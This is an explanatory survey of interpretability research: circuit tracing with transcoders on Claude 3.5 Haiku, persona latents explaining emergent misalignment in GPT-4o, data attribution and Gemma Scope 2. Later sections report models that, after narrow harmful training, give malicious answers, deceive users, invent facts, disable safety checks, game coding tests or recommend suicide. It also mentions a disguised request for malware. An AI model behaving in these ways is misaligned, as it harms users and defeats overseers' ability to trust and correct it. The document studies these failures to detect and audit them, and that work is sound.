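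In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced Anthropic's method for tracing computations with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ, the code a and the predicted output ŷ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(Wₑ(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_d(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ

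Training minimises the squared error of the predicted outputs plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each latent i, where dᵢ joins all the latent's atoms into one vector and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty hardly shrinks strong activations. If c‖dᵢ‖ is 1, the penalty is 0.96λ for an activation of 2 and almost exactly λ for an activation of 4.

Replacing every MLP output with the cross-layer transcoder's prediction turns the original model into a "replacement model". The largest one built for an 18-layer research model used 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

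A model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, to those of the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

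With these parts fixed, each latent contributes its activation times a fixed weight to the input of another latent, and these contributions are added together. Suppose a latent for Dallas has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent for Texas, so it contributes 1.5. If another latent contributes −0.4 and the transcoder's errors contribute 0.3, the total input is 1.4. If the Texas latent has a threshold of 1, this input makes it active. Without the Dallas latent, the input would be −0.1 and the Texas latent would be inactive.

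An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the latents, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning step removes about nine tenths of the latents and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar latents by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million latents. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". This answer might come from an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas, or from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

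The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for saying a capital to favour "Austin". The researchers tested this route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

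This is better evidence than the 2024 Kobe Bryant experiment, which identified which latents mattered but not how they were connected. The change to "Sacramento" is especially informative because it depends on the intermediate step. Some measured effects on other latents are less informative because the editing method guarantees them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

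The researchers also asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", the last word changed only if they made the edit at the line break. They found such planning latents in about half of the poems they studied.

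When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some latents estimate the size of the sum while others compute its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues had already described similar rules of thumb by studying neurons. The transcoder also identified intermediate latents that connect inputs to results, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does.

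Many failures come from copying the attention patterns, because the graph then can't show why the model attended to one word over another. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct.

A different weakness appeared with a request for malicious software disguised by odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but at the disguised words the graph was almost entirely transcoder error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Safety researchers would particularly want an explanation of how a model handles disguised requests.

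Labels were another source of error. For addition, the researchers could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each latent was active. This revealed many mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary text examples. For instance, they had labeled the latent for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5". Researchers can't check a latent connected with refusal or deception this completely.

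Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer and with the model's own neurons, ignoring weak neuron activations. The cross-layer transcoder did best on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction, and the neurons did worst. This partly answers the complaint in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* about the lack of comparisons with neurons.

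The cross-layer design also makes graphs shorter, but sometimes less accurate. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents kept reactivating one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model repeats the step at each layer.

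In a more general check, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an edit but became much worse over many layers. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for open-weight models, so outsiders can run such checks.

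### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues had discovered that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find out why, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the original model before it learned to act as an assistant:

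1. They ran GPT-4o before and after the harmful training on 44 test questions, and measured how much each latent's average activation had changed.
2. They selected 1,000 latents, mainly by how much their activation had risen.
3. They added each latent's atom to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted the strongest candidates' atoms in the misaligned models to see whether this restored normal behaviour.
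4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten latents with the largest effects.

The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts instructing a model to play one. Several other latents responded to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned these characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely. The characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the misalignment spreads.

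In the main comparison, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The researchers had chosen the latent using misaligned models, so a harder test is whether it responds in new situations. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent's activation rose substantially, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

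Wang and colleagues propose using such latents as an early warning. The results support using them to detect bad training data. But the models trained on 5% bad data never showed misalignment on the test, so as a prediction of those models' behaviour, the warning might have been a false alarm.

### What simpler methods found

Other researchers have controlled emergent misalignment without a dictionary. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Soligo and others, who applied difference-in-means to misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models behave better. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. A LessWrong post, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, describes similar "persona vectors" from another group, which can be used to monitor and control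 the effect.

OpenAI also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving bad answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy" persona or a character from a known jailbreak. These references gave a strong hint about personas, and another language model could count them without access to the activations.

Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment, and the researchers did not need to know which latents were involved.

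Wang and colleagues say that they nonetheless made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods. Their report is useful because they tried both, but they did not measure the difference. The dictionary's clearest advantage was that it suggested explanations nobody had specified. For example, models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more strongly than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they also gave more satirical answers. A difference between aligned and misaligned answers would not alone have led researchers to look for sarcasm.

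### Looking for problems nobody has named

In the GPT-4o study, the researchers already knew about the bad behaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. They also compared models before and after brief training on narrow data, which probably made the relevant change easy to see. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real audit would usually be harder.

To make the test more realistic, they ranked latents using only the training data, without the 44 test questions. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor reading the list might therefore have suspected a problem, but confirming which latents caused it still required questions that revealed the bad behaviour.

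In a second case, the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks, such as changing a test so that faulty code would pass. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In separate tests, the model had become more likely to deceive users, invent facts and disable safety checks.

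The researchers compared latents before and after this training and found one for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Strengthening either in the original GPT-4o increased all three kinds of bad behaviour. But the researchers had found these latents using prompts from the three behavioural tests, so the tests came first. The toxic persona latent is better evidence for early detection because the researchers had selected it for a different problem.

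In the same study, a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request sometimes recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary difficulties. This problem was unexpected, but researchers could find it by reading and grading the answers.

Further evidence comes from an auditing game run by Marks and others, in which the teams did not know the model's bad behaviour beforehand. Wang and colleagues report that some teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. Marks has noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The game therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to a real discovery, but not that they were necessary for it.

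### From latents to web pages

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a large text collection for the origins of the learned characters proposed to explain emergent misalignment. They first compared four open-weight models before and after harmful training. As in GPT-4o, latents for sarcasm and jailbreak characters became more active, along with latents for deception and manipulation. Latents related to safety and to being an assistant became less active.

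Strengthening individual latents made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and other edits brought misaligned models almost back to normal. These results agree with OpenAI's, and other researchers can repeat the experiments because the models are public.

Vetter and colleagues then searched one million web documents from an open collection of training text for matches to the latents. The results repeatedly included stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. A dictionary is useful here because it can turn a change inside a model into a query, without anyone having to guess that villains are relevant. An ordinary search for stories about villains would be a fair baseline, but only once someone had thought to look for them. Finding documents that match a latent does not establish that they created it. Testing that directly would require training models with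 and without such documents and comparing them.

### Gemma Scope 2 and pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, nine months after its interpretability team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that the release was a response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study models and trace their computations. The release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

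The collection includes SAEs, skip-transcoders and transcoders that span several layers. Skip-transcoders add a direct linear path from an MLP's input to its output, so the latents need to reconstruct only what that path misses. The multi-layer transcoders are for the kind of circuit tracing that Anthropic introduced.

The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. Small groups of latents have to reconstruct the activations both on their own and with the rest of the dictionary, which discourages absorption. In the earlier spelling example, the activations were (1, 0) for most words starting with S and (1, 1) for "short". If a small group contains the general S latent but not the one for "short", its squared error on "short" is 2 when the S latent is off and 1 when it is on with a weight of 1. Training therefore penalizes the small group's extra error when the S latent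 is off, while an ordinary SAE has no such penalty. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps find more useful concepts and resolve flaws.

The release is consistent with the March decision, because the team had said it would keep using SAEs as tools. Google DeepMind hopes researchers will use the collection to audit AI agents and address jailbreaks, hallucinations and flattery, but these uses have not been demonstrated.

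In the same month, the team described its general approach as pragmatic. Barez and colleagues use "pragmatic interpretability" for research that develops safety measures by testing them on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. They contrast it with "ambitious interpretability", which aims to understand completely how a model works. On the pragmatic view, a dictionary is worth using whenever it is the best available tool, even if its atoms are not the model's own features. This standard is easier to meet than complete understanding, but it requires comparing dictionaries with simpler tools.

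### Reading activations in words

Some newer alternatives to sparse autoencoders are meant to express activations directly in words. The simplest, the logit lens, applies a model's final step to activations from the middle of the model to show which next words they already make likely. Patchscopes insert an activation into a different prompt so that the model describes it. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations.

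These methods can describe a combination of concepts in a sentence, so a researcher doesn't have to piece together a meaning from hundreds of latents. But a fluent description can be wrong, and a language model that has learned what people usually ask about may give a plausible answer without using the activations. Researchers can test for this with the same kinds of shuffling and editing they use to check latent labels.

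SAEs remain in use alongside these methods. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lists SAE evaluations and circuit tracing next to newer tools, including "natural language autoencoders". Lamsiyah and colleagues still see dictionaries as useful for exploration, where a researcher can reuse one set of latents for many questions.

Barez and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioural tests alone cannot reliably detect a model that behaves well during training to deceive its developers. But they are unsure whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. In addition to the familiar defects of SAEs, they warn that interpretability research can create false confidence from a partial explanation and take resources from other safety work.
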